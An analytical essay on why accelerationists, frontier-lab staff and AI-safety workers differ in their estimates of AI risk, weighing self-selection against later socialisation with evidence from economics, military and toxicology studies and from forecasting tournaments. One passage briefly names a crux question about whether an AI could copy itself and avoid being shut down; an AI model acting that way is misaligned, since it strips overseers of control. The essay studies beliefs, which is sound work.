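Torres argues that accelerationists and the effective altruists who worry about AI differ mainly over the risk from AI. Both expect AI to transform civilisation and want it to spread through space. Torres quotes Verdon as giving an existential catastrophe from AI "zero or near zero probability". If risk is the only difference, p(doom) should be enough to tell the two groups apart.

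A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Let B be the lives saved by getting powerful AI a year sooner, V the lives lost in a catastrophe, and d the amount by which a year's delay would lower the probability of that catastrophe. Counting only lives, delay is better if

d × V > B

A person's p(doom) doesn't appear in this formula, though it sets an upper limit on d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 40 million and V is 8 billion. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.5 percentage points. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% who thinks it would lower the risk by only 0.1 points should favour speed, while someone at 2% who thinks it would lower the risk by a whole point should favour delay. On these numbers, a p(doom) below 0.5% is sufficient but not necessary to make a person an accelerationist.

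Barnett thinks a violent takeover is unlikely and that a pause would do little to prevent one. According to the 2026 discussion, some accelerationists would rush ahead even with a high p(doom), because they think nothing can lower it.

People can also disagree about V. Those who care about the distant future count everyone who might ever live, which makes V so large that almost any reduction in risk justifies delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that AIs that replaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation and could spread through space. The essay treats replacement as a serious concern but denies that it would destroy the whole future. Someone could therefore accept all of a worried effective altruist's forecasts and still reject the case for delay, because they disagree about what would be lost.

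The two sides don't fully agree about AI's power either. Verdon told Fridman that he expects steady exponential growth, not a sudden takeoff. He also argued that using AI to control the physical world takes a lot of costly data, which "keeps things in check". So he thinks AI is safer partly because he expects it to be less powerful than worried people expect. In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion and predicted transformative AI in 2045 or later, but they expected it to eventually double the economy every year or two.

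Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that opinions about the danger of AI closely track expectations of how far it will accelerate research. This was her impression of experts in general, not a survey of accelerationists. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely both to name existential risk and to want AI as quickly as possible. The two claims seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Accelerationists and worried people may both expect AGI, unlike those who think AI is overhyped, but the worried may be more likely to expect it to arrive suddenly. A survey that asked only whether AI will transform the world would miss the two groups' disagreement about how much time people will have to correct mistakes.

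## Studies of other occupations that separate selection from later change

No study appears to have measured people's beliefs about AI before they joined a lab, a safety organisation or e/acc and then followed them for years. Researchers have done this kind of study with economics students and soldiers, to find out whether they were already different from other people when they started or became different afterwards.

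### What a measurement before entry adds

A survey of staff and outsiders gives a single gap. If researchers also put the question to both groups before anyone joined, they can split that gap in two:

gap now = gap before joining + (change among joiners − change among others)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students who later join a lab have an average p(doom) of 14%, and similar students who go on to work elsewhere average 8%. Three years later, the averages are 24% and 14%. The gap is now 10 points, of which 6 existed beforehand. The lab staff's estimates rose by 10 points, but those of people elsewhere rose by 6, so only 4 points of the lab staff's increase can be attributed to working at the lab.

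This comparison works only if the joiners would have changed as much as everyone else had they not joined. People whose worry is already growing may be the most likely to apply, and their worry might have kept growing wherever they worked. Two or three measurements before they joined would show such a trend.

### Economics students

Economists often assume that people act in their own interest, and critics have long suspected that teaching this makes students selfish. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players each chose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing.

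In 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Men defected more than women, but after adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game, economics majors were still about 17 percentage points more likely to defect. The gap almost disappeared when players could promise each other that they would cooperate.

To find out whether the courses were responsible, Frank and colleagues compared students in different years, using the games without promises. In the first two years of university, economics majors defected 73.7% of the time and other students 53.7%. In the last two years, the figures were 70.0% and 40.2%. Other students seemed to become more cooperative with age while economics majors hardly changed, and the researchers took this as a sign that training played a part. However, two thirds of the 30-point gap among older students already existed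 among the younger ones. The study also compared different students rather than following the same ones over time, and some who disliked economics may have switched to another subject.

Their second test followed the same students over time, asking them in September and again in December whether they would report a billing error in their favour and return a lost envelope containing $100. One economics class had a lecturer who stressed the prisoner's dilemma, another had a specialist in Maoist China, and a third group was studying astronomy. The first class moved furthest towards dishonest answers and the astronomers moved least. The two economics classes had given nearly the same answers in September, so differences between the students who chose each lecturer don't easily explain the result. But the test included only one class per lecturer, so some other difference between the classes could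 explain it. Frank and colleagues call their evidence on training "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that economists differ.

Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, had much better data. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich could tick a box to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students or 5 francs to one for foreign students. Frey and Meier obtained 96,783 of these decisions, made by 28,586 students over five semesters.

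Overall, economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. When students first had to decide, before attending any lectures, the figures were 68.0% and 72.8%, so the lectures can't have caused that initial gap of nearly five points.

To test whether studying economics widened the gap in giving, Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions with the same student's earlier ones, much as Stern compared job offers made to the same biologist. Comparing older students with younger ones could have been misleading, because many students fail an exam after about two years and leave. Only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once are informative, since the decisions of those who always or never gave don't vary between semesters. Among these 7,129 students, an extra semester of economics had no statistically significant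 effect on giving. Doctoral students in economics, who had received the most training, gave about as often as other doctoral students.

Business students accounted for almost all of the selection effect. Students chose between economics and business after two years, and Frey and Meier could see whether some of them had donated before that choice. Among these students, 73% of those who later chose economics had donated, compared with 61% of those who later chose business. So even within one department, people who went on to different careers already differed.

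Frey and Meier conclude that selection explains the difference and indoctrination doesn't, but one of their results fits this less well. Among the students who changed their minds, those in other subjects were more likely to give later than on the first occasion, while economics students were not. Frey and Meier take this to mean that economics students didn't change. But by the formula above, not rising with the other students counts as a change, and it may have come from lectures, new friends or something else about their first months.

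The two studies also measured different things. Frey and Meier point out that students in a laboratory game may play the answer they learned in class without behaving that way elsewhere. Training could therefore affect how economists play a game without affecting whether they give 12 francs to other students.

Schooling may already have influenced students' first decision at Zurich. Students from high schools that specialised in economics were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give, and Frey and Meier couldn't tell whether those schools had attracted less generous pupils or made pupils less generous. The same problem arises with AI recruits who spent years on LessWrong before applying.

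### Soldiers

Germany used to require young men to do military service, or civilian service if they objected. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, tested young men's personalities in high school and followed the men for six years. Those who later chose the military were already less agreeable (less warm and considerate), less anxious and less open to new experience in high school, so these differences reflect selection rather than the effects of service.

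The researchers then looked for later change by matching soldiers with civilians who had similar personalities beforehand. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that 241 soldiers and 628 civilians were tested again two years after the first test. Both groups had become more agreeable, as young adults usually do, but agreeableness had risen by 0.32 standard deviations among the civilians and 0.21 among the soldiers.

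The soldiers became more agreeable, but by about 0.11 standard deviations less than similar civilian men, and they were still less agreeable than those men five years after training. Without the civilian comparison, the researchers might have credited the army with the soldiers' increase. Surveying only a frontier lab's staff could lead to the same mistake.

Matching makes the groups alike only in what the researchers measured, so they may still have differed in something else, such as their politics. The study also compared army service with civilian service rather than with ordinary life. If civilian service made men kinder, that would explain part of the gap. A study that compared lab staff with people at safety nonprofits would have the same problem, since both workplaces could be changing the people who work there.

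Jackson considers the effect small in Washington University in St. Louis' *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable* (2012). He also describes basic training as one of the few situations in which someone else controls a person's whole day and tries to replace their individuality. An AI lab has nothing like that control over its staff. But psychologists regard personality as one of the hardest things about a person to change, and opinions about AI are much easier to change, so a lab's effect on those opinions could still be larger than the army's effect on personality.

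A newer study, *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland* by Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, found that the traits that set soldiers apart at the start were partly different from those that changed during training. It compared 1,191 soldiers with 441 civilians over a period that included 18 weeks of basic training. The soldiers arrived more conscientious and less open-minded than the civilians, and during training they gained more in conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability and self-esteem. After training, the two groups changed at similar rates.

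The soldiers started out different in conscientiousness and became more so during training, as happened with agreeableness in Germany. If the same happens at AI workplaces, proving that recruits were worried before they joined won't show that the job left them unchanged. The Swiss results after training are uncertain, because the number of participants fell from 1,632 at the first test to as few as 288 at a later one. Those who kept answering may have been unusually conscientious already.

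### One job, two posters

Following people over time shows who joined, but not what attracted them. To study what attracts people, researchers can vary what they hear about a job. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind from 2010, when Zambia's government was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Officials worried that offering a career in the civil service would attract ambitious people who cared less about their neighbours.

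Recruitment posters in some districts read "gain skills and boost your career", while those in the others read "Want to serve your community?" The job and the entry requirements were the same. The experimenters assigned the posters to districts, so the districts should have been alike on average in everything else, and any difference between the two sets of applicants must come from the posters or from chance.

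The experimenters also had to make sure that the posters didn't affect how people worked once hired, so all recruits received the same information about career prospects when they joined. They then trained together for a year. The two groups differed before the training in how much they thought career benefits mattered, but their views had converged by the end. A survey done only after that year would have missed what had drawn them to the job. Surveys of AI staff, who have often been in their jobs for years, could easily miss what drew those staff to their work.

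The career posters attracted applicants who were more able on average but less concerned with helping others. Among the most able applicants, however, concern for others was equally high under both posters, and the hiring panels mostly chose from this group. The people hired through the career posters were therefore more able than those hired through the other posters, and just as concerned with helping others. They made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight young children fell by 25% in the areas they served.

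Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what applicants could earn elsewhere. In an invented example, concern for the community runs from 0 to 10, and people apply if their concern at least equals the value of their best alternative. Someone whose alternative is worth 4 applies only with a concern of 4 or more. The most able applicant has an alternative worth 10, and so needs a concern of 10. If a career poster makes the job worth 2 points more, the person whose alternative is worth 4 needs a concern of only 2, which lowers the average concern among applicants. The most able applicant now has an alternative worth 12, and still needs a concern of 10.

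This reasoning applies well to safety nonprofits. If METR paid somewhat more, the extra applicants who could have worked at a frontier lab would probably still care a good deal about METR's work. The reasoning applies poorly to the labs because they already pay more than almost any alternative.

Better rewards can sometimes put off committed people. Ashraf and colleagues cite an experiment by Deserranno in which the prospect of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited candidates from applying for a job with a nonprofit. The job combined health work with sales, so candidates may have taken high pay as a sign that it was mostly about selling.

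### Opinions about risk

Toxicologists' judgements about whether chemicals are dangerous are closer to beliefs about AI risk than generosity or agreeableness are. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a study by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic first published in 1992, surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Those who worked for industry thought chemicals more benign than those who worked in universities or government did, a difference the researchers called "affiliation bias".

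*Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports responses to the statement that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in people. In the American survey, 22% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees. When the survey was repeated in Canada in 1993, the figures were 42.1%, 58.3% and 56.4% respectively. The Canadian gap between industry and universities is in the same direction as the American one, but at 16 points it could be due to chance, because each Canadian group contained only 37 to 60 people.

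The Canadian toxicologists also rated a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. About 70% agreed, regardless of who employed them. Industry toxicologists were more doubtful than the others only when the animal test had found cancer, the result that would hurt their employers. General scepticism about animal tests can't explain why their doubt was limited to that case.

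It still doesn't show when the pattern arose. Chemical companies may hire people who already find such results unconvincing, or their staff may learn to look for flaws in them. Legitimate experience could also contribute, since Slovic and colleagues found that industry toxicologists had done more work with humans and more product testing. They warn that separating these causes would take research designed to do so.

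*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) goes a little further towards separating selection from later change, using data on 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. If nuclear employers mostly hire physicists and engineers, their staff will be less worried for that reason alone. But independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations, for private research laboratories or as business consultants.

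Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, describe what appears to be the same sample, drawn from members of a large scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico. About 70% of those invited replied, compared with about one in ten in the recent surveys of AI researchers, so response bias is much less of a worry. But the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether their views or their jobs came first.

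A later project compared two groups that look a lot like frontier labs and safety organisations. In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) surveyed staff of the US nuclear energy and weapons laboratories and members of a campaigning network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists. They asked both groups whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer, a question on which the evidence was unclear. Some scientists think doses below a threshold are harmless, others that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, and others that small doses do disproportionate harm.

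Barke and colleagues separated scientists' beliefs about radiation from their views on what safety standards should assume. A physicist may think radiation is probably harmless below some dose and still want the rules to assume otherwise, in case she is wrong. Similarly, an AI researcher with a p(doom) of 1% may sign a statement asking for the means to slow AI development. Surveys of AI workplaces need to cover both beliefs and policy views, because people may choose an employer for its caution while agreeing with everyone else about the facts.

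### What doesn't carry over to AI

At Zurich nearly all of the difference seems to have come from selection, but in the two armies both selection and later change contributed, so these studies don't support a general rule that beliefs come first. Their methods are more useful than their results for studying people in AI, though some of the methods need changing.

Ashraf and colleagues could spread their two posters over 48 districts, so one unusual district hardly mattered. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a researcher who gave one advertisement to OpenAI and another to Anthropic couldn't separate the effect of the advertisements from the other differences between the two labs. The staff of one lab also live through the same events, so 500 people at Anthropic who become more worried after a single incident are closer to one observation than to 500.

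The money at stake also differs. Zambia's health workers started on $290 a month and the Zurich students were deciding about 12 francs, whereas a lab's shares can make its staff rich. The wording of an advertisement may hardly affect who applies to such a lab, so an experiment on wording would be more informative at a nonprofit or a fellowship.

The facts about AI also change while people work on it, so a lab researcher's p(doom) should respond to new evidence in a way that a soldier's agreeableness would not. A comparison group can control for news that everyone hears, but not for what staff learn from unreleased models. A study couldn't distinguish the effect of that private knowledge from the influence of colleagues.

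Timing could help show whether staff changed their views because of what they learned or because of colleagues or incentives. Suppose a lab's staff become more worried in March, after testing a model that the public first sees in September. If outsiders' estimates of the risk rise to a similar level once they have used the model, the staff had probably learned something real. If outsiders use it for months and their estimates don't change, colleagues or incentives become a more likely explanation. The test isn't perfect, since outsiders may be copying the staff's warnings.

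### A study of people entering AI

A study of AI workers would have to begin before they choose an employer. Researchers could recruit students in the last years of machine-learning degrees, along with engineers who haven't yet worked on advanced AI, and question them repeatedly as they join labs, nonprofits, universities and ordinary companies.

| When | Whom to ask | What the answers would separate |
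|---|---|---|
| Twice before they look for work, a year apart | Students and engineers | Beliefs held before the job search from a trend already under way |
| When they apply | All applicants, including those the employer turns down | Self-selection from screening |
| On the first day and every six months | Recruits, rejected applicants and people working elsewhere | Change caused by the workplace from change that everyone shares |
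| When they leave and a year later | Leavers | Attrition from socialisation, and lasting beliefs from ones that fade |

Each time, participants would give their p(doom) for a fixed outcome and date, say when they expect AI to outperform people at most jobs, and say how cautious they think developers should be. They would also record how long they have followed the subject, which would help to test whether following it for a long time explains both the worry and the job. It would be worth adding a version of the toxicologists' question, in which participants judge whether a type of safety test is a good guide to how a model will behave, then judge it again after reading about an alarming result. If lab staff lost confidence in the test after reading about the result and academics didn't, researchers could check whether the same staff had also lost confidence when they were asked as students.

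The study should include a choice that costs participants money, because people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. In an anonymous survey by Frey and Meier, 73% of students said they gave to the funds, but only 68% did. Participants in the AI study could receive $50 and decide how much to keep and how much to give to AI safety, global health or a group that campaigns for faster AI development.

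It would need a lot of people. A common rule of thumb for detecting a difference between two groups is

people needed in each group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If p(doom) has a standard deviation of 20 points and researchers want to detect a difference of 5, they need 256 people in each group. If one student in 20 goes on to a frontier lab, they must start with about 5,100 students. If participants dropped out as fast as in the Swiss study, they would have to start with about 29,000, so spending heavily on keeping participants in the study would be worthwhile.

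Two experiments could run alongside this work. In one, a job board could randomly show each user one of two accurate descriptions of the same safety vacancy, one about preventing catastrophe and the other about interesting research. Randomising users rather than employers avoids the problem of too few employers. Researchers would need to record users' beliefs first, because reading about catastrophe might change their answers.

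The other experiment would use fellowships that have more good applicants than places. Organisers could accept the strongest applicants, reject the weakest and choose among the rest by lottery. Any later difference in belief between those who won the lottery and those who lost it would be an effect of the fellowship. This would be the cleanest available test of socialisation, but only for borderline applicants, who would probably all be interested in AI risk already.

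A university or another outside body would have to hold the answers to keep them confidential. The advertisement test, the lottery and the survey of applicants all need cooperation from job boards, fellowships or labs. The survey of students doesn't, and researchers could start it with the next graduating class.

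## How far to discount the opinions of a self-selected group

Nobody has run such a study yet, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust these groups without knowing how their members formed their views. A group's average opinion is the easiest thing to look up, but self-selection alone can make it misleading. In the invented example below, 1,000 researchers hold different views on AI risk, and the more worried ones are more likely to join safety organisations.

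| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Joiners | Share who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 10% | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| 20% | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The 1,000 researchers have a mean estimate of 7.9% and a median of 5%. The 50 joiners have a mean of about 28% and a median of 20%, although nobody has changed their mind. The other 950 average 6.8%, so a survey would show a gap of 21 points between the two groups.

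The joiners' average also changes little when the evidence changes. Suppose the signs of danger were stronger and the researchers had noticed, so that 200 of them were at 1%, 300 at 5%, 250 at 10%, 150 at 20% and 100 at 50%. Their mean would be 12.2%, more than 50% higher than before. If people at each level joined at the same rates as before, the joiners' mean would rise only from 28% to 32%, and their median would stay at 20%. The number of joiners would rise much more, from 50 to 81. A high average among safety staff is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is high. A surge in applications would be stronger evidence, though people also apply because a field has money.

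If we knew the joining rates, we could correct for the selection. In the invented example, dividing the 20 joiners who put the risk at 50% by their joining rate of 40% gives the 50 researchers who hold that view. But nobody knows the rates for real safety organisations, so the 25% median at the 2026 summit on existential risk could have come from a profession about as calm as the invented one or from a much more worried one.

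### Why the doubters go missing

The forecaster Nuño Sempere applied this reasoning to the arguments themselves in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He put the chance of doom at around 10% but thought that people who said 80% were mistaken. One of his reasons was "selection effects at the level of which arguments are discovered and distributed". A small, clever community had spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into the case against. A fellow forecaster he quotes compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the idea absurd rarely spend years rebutting it, so the best sceptical case may never get written.

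Sempere drew on an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, later quoted at length in Noosphere89's *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025). Trammell describes people hearing arguments for a surprising claim in rounds. Those who find the first round weak turn to something else, and only the rest hear the next round.

Suppose the case for AI risk has five steps, each step convinces 80% of the people who hear it, and the rest stop listening. Of 1,000 people, about 410 reach the fifth step and 328 accept it. So 80% of the people who hear the whole case believe it, but only 33% would if all 1,000 heard it to the end. The believers will also feel surer than they should, because whichever step a sceptic rejects, four in five of the people who heard that step accepted it.

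This would happen whether the claim was true or false. One reader of Trammell's essay doubted that this effect could protect a false claim for ever, since people who got past the strong early arguments would eventually meet the weak ones. That seems right for subjects where weak arguments are easy to spot. *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many arguments about AI risk are qualitative, including the claim that AIs with different goals will seek similar means. Mistakes in such arguments are harder to catch than mistakes in a calculation.

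AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* similarly argued that experts' dates for human-level AI are probably too early, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI. In the predictions AI Impacts had collected, people working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers. AI Impacts treated that gap as roughly the largest the bias could be, but admitted that the AGI researchers might have known more. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so adding two decades to the AGI researchers' dates would probably have been a mistake.

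### What the critics of discounting say

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to Sempere that every widely held claim has some selection behind it. People probably assert twelve-syllable sentences a little less often than eleven-syllable ones, he wrote, but this doesn't stop anyone from judging whether a sentence is true. When both sides have argued for decades, he argued, selection only means readers must spend a bit longer looking for the best arguments. He also thought machine learning researchers, whose field is much bigger than AI safety, had reasons to play the danger down.

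Bensinger's remedy is right for people who can judge the arguments, but many outsiders look to experts' opinions because they can't. They can instead check whether critics address the main points, which is often easier than working out who is right. Raemon, a LessWrong user who commented on Noosphere89's post, describes doing this. He held back from accepting the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever people talking him into something false. Over four years he read the critics' replies and found that many didn't address the main points, and this did more to persuade him. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies count for something, but thought the selection was so hard to remove that arguments could supply only limited evidence.

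Safety staff may also be worried because they know more. In the invented example, the 50 researchers at 50% may have studied the question longest and been right. In that case the joiners' 28% would be a better estimate than the profession's 7.9%, and an outsider who discounted it would be discounting the most useful opinions available. The average is the same whether people joined because of a hunch or because of years of study.

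Selection can distort the comparison group too. In a forum discussion of forecasting studies, one commenter noted that any forecaster who became seriously worried about AI might already have left forecasting for safety work. Suppose 10 of 100 forecasters put the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%, for a mean of 2.9%. If five of the worried ones leave, the mean falls to 2.0%. The median stays at 1%, so this objection matters less for studies that report medians.

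Discounting may also reward exaggeration. An 80,000 Hours employee raised this worry in a reply to Sempere, saying they already "defer at a discount" to people with high estimates, which is partly how they ended up near 5%. If outsiders routinely halve whatever safety researchers say, a researcher who believes 20% has a reason to say 40%, and researchers who don't exaggerate have their estimates halved anyway.

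### The same test for labs and accelerationists

Accelerationists can be drawn from the same 1,000 researchers. If 36 who put the risk at 1% and four who put it at 5% adopt the e/acc label, the movement's average estimate is 1.4%. That average is no better evidence that AI is safe than the safety staff's 28% is that AI is dangerous, because both groups come from the same population and nobody in it has changed their mind.

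Frontier labs are harder to assess because their staff are selected for more than one belief. New staff probably arrive expecting fast progress, and their shares and pride in the work may make them more willing to believe that building powerful AI is safe. But some, like the imaginary Asha, join because they're worried. An outsider can't tell whether to adjust a lab's average p(doom) up or down without knowing how many of its staff are like her.

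Guessing at people's motives doesn't settle how far to discount their opinions, because either side can be accused of having a motive, and that gives no reason to believe the other. In the same forum discussion, someone argued that safety workers' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. Another commenter replied that developers' profits depend on the risk looking low, and that the same argument would apply equally well to nuclear war or climate change.

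### Forecasters and experts argue it out

If worried people are simply better informed, sceptics should become more worried after studying the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. Participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats, shared their reasoning in teams, and could earn money by persuading others. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

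The experts were themselves a selected group. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered disease. Knowing a lot about AI wouldn't make someone more afraid of nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably comes from a general outlook, or from having read the same books.

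Participants blamed the format for some of the stubbornness. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and by then he had forgotten the details.

The figures may also depend on how people were asked to express them. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to such questions.

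For the follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The participants read, wrote and held video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

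| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, and "powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. Even the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

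By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This counts against the idea that sceptics would agree with safety researchers if they knew the arguments, which Field's survey had suggested about machine-learning researchers in general, and equally against the idea that worried people would calm down if they met capable sceptics. But the institute had picked people with strong views, who are probably harder to persuade than a researcher who has never thought much about AI risk.

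The groups mostly disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long chains of reasoning. Sceptics started from the observation that change is usually slow, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar body would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

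People in both groups also said it would tell them a lot if their peers changed their minds. That's reasonable, because a trusted colleague may have seen something new. But because colleagues influence each other in this way, agreement among fifty of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who formed their opinions separately.

### What has happened since

Some of the forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from 2025, scored 38 of the tournament's questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI then made on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. For one of these, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts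 8.6%.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. These records therefore don't help in choosing which side to believe.

The institute now regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, including technical staff at frontier labs. The typical panellist expected much slower progress than the labs' leaders, who predicted human-level AI or better by 2026 to 2029. The leaders' public statements are therefore a poor guide to what people in industry expect. But the early surveys asked about AI's progress and effects, and people could still sort strongly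 between employers by their views on extinction.

Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a change comparable to electricity's. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Watching AI improve apparently changed a good many minds, which months of paid debate in 2022 had mostly failed to do.

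This suggests discounting experts' opinions more on how dangerous AI will be than on how powerful it will become. People with different backgrounds and incentives are arriving at similar answers about its power, but they don't yet agree about its danger. In the same 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

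### What to use instead of an average

An outsider can start with what the opposing groups agree on. The sceptics and the concerned were chosen because they disagreed, yet both put the chance of powerful AI this century at about 90%, which selection can't easily explain. Several sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". For someone deciding whether governments should prepare at all, it may not matter much which group is right.

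When the groups disagree, it helps to identify which step in the argument they disagree about and ask people who know about it. One disagreement in the 2023 study was about whether killing every human would remain difficult for a very advanced AI. Biologists and military planners know something about this, and few of them chose their careers because of their views on AI.

Track records are useful mainly for claims about the near future. Someone who said in 2022 that AI would soon win mathematical medals deserves more attention on what AI will do next year, but the tournament gives no reason to trust them more about extinction. An outsider could also consult AI models, which did not choose to join any of these groups. In July 2026 the institute reported that the best models forecast as well as superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human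 scores date from 2024, though Good Judgment runs a superforecasting business and so has an interest in the answer. Selection still affects the models' views, because labs train them and they learn about AI risk largely from what self-selected people have written.

Writing that predates a job can show that the job didn't create a belief, as Carlsmith's does for Anthropic and Barnett's does for Mechanize. But it can't rule out selection, because the belief may be why the person took the job. People who abandoned their original view are more informative. Bensinger says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began as an attempt to build AGI as fast as possible, until its founder looked harder at his assumption that all would go well. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, later withdrew because he found the institute too gloomy. Sevilla set up Epoch to learn about AI's risks and became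 less worried. These people moved in opposite directions, but each had some reason to keep the view they gave up.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence than expected ones. To account for a statement, an outsider multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by the chance of the statement if it is, divided by the chance of the statement if it isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the outsider starts with a 20% estimate that the danger is serious. A safety researcher would give a warning 90% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't, so hearing one raises the estimate only to 22%. A sales manager at a lab might give a warning 20% of the time if the danger is serious and 5% if it isn't, so her warning would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. If the safety researcher said instead that there was little to fear, the estimate would fall from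 20% to 11%. The sales manager's warning would be weaker evidence if she were about to start a rival company or publish a book.

A lab employee's warning is weaker evidence of danger if a reporter went looking for someone who would give one. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 250 would give a warning even if the danger were small and 1,000 would if it were serious. A reporter could easily find three alarming interviews in either case, so an outsider needs to know what share of the staff would say the same.
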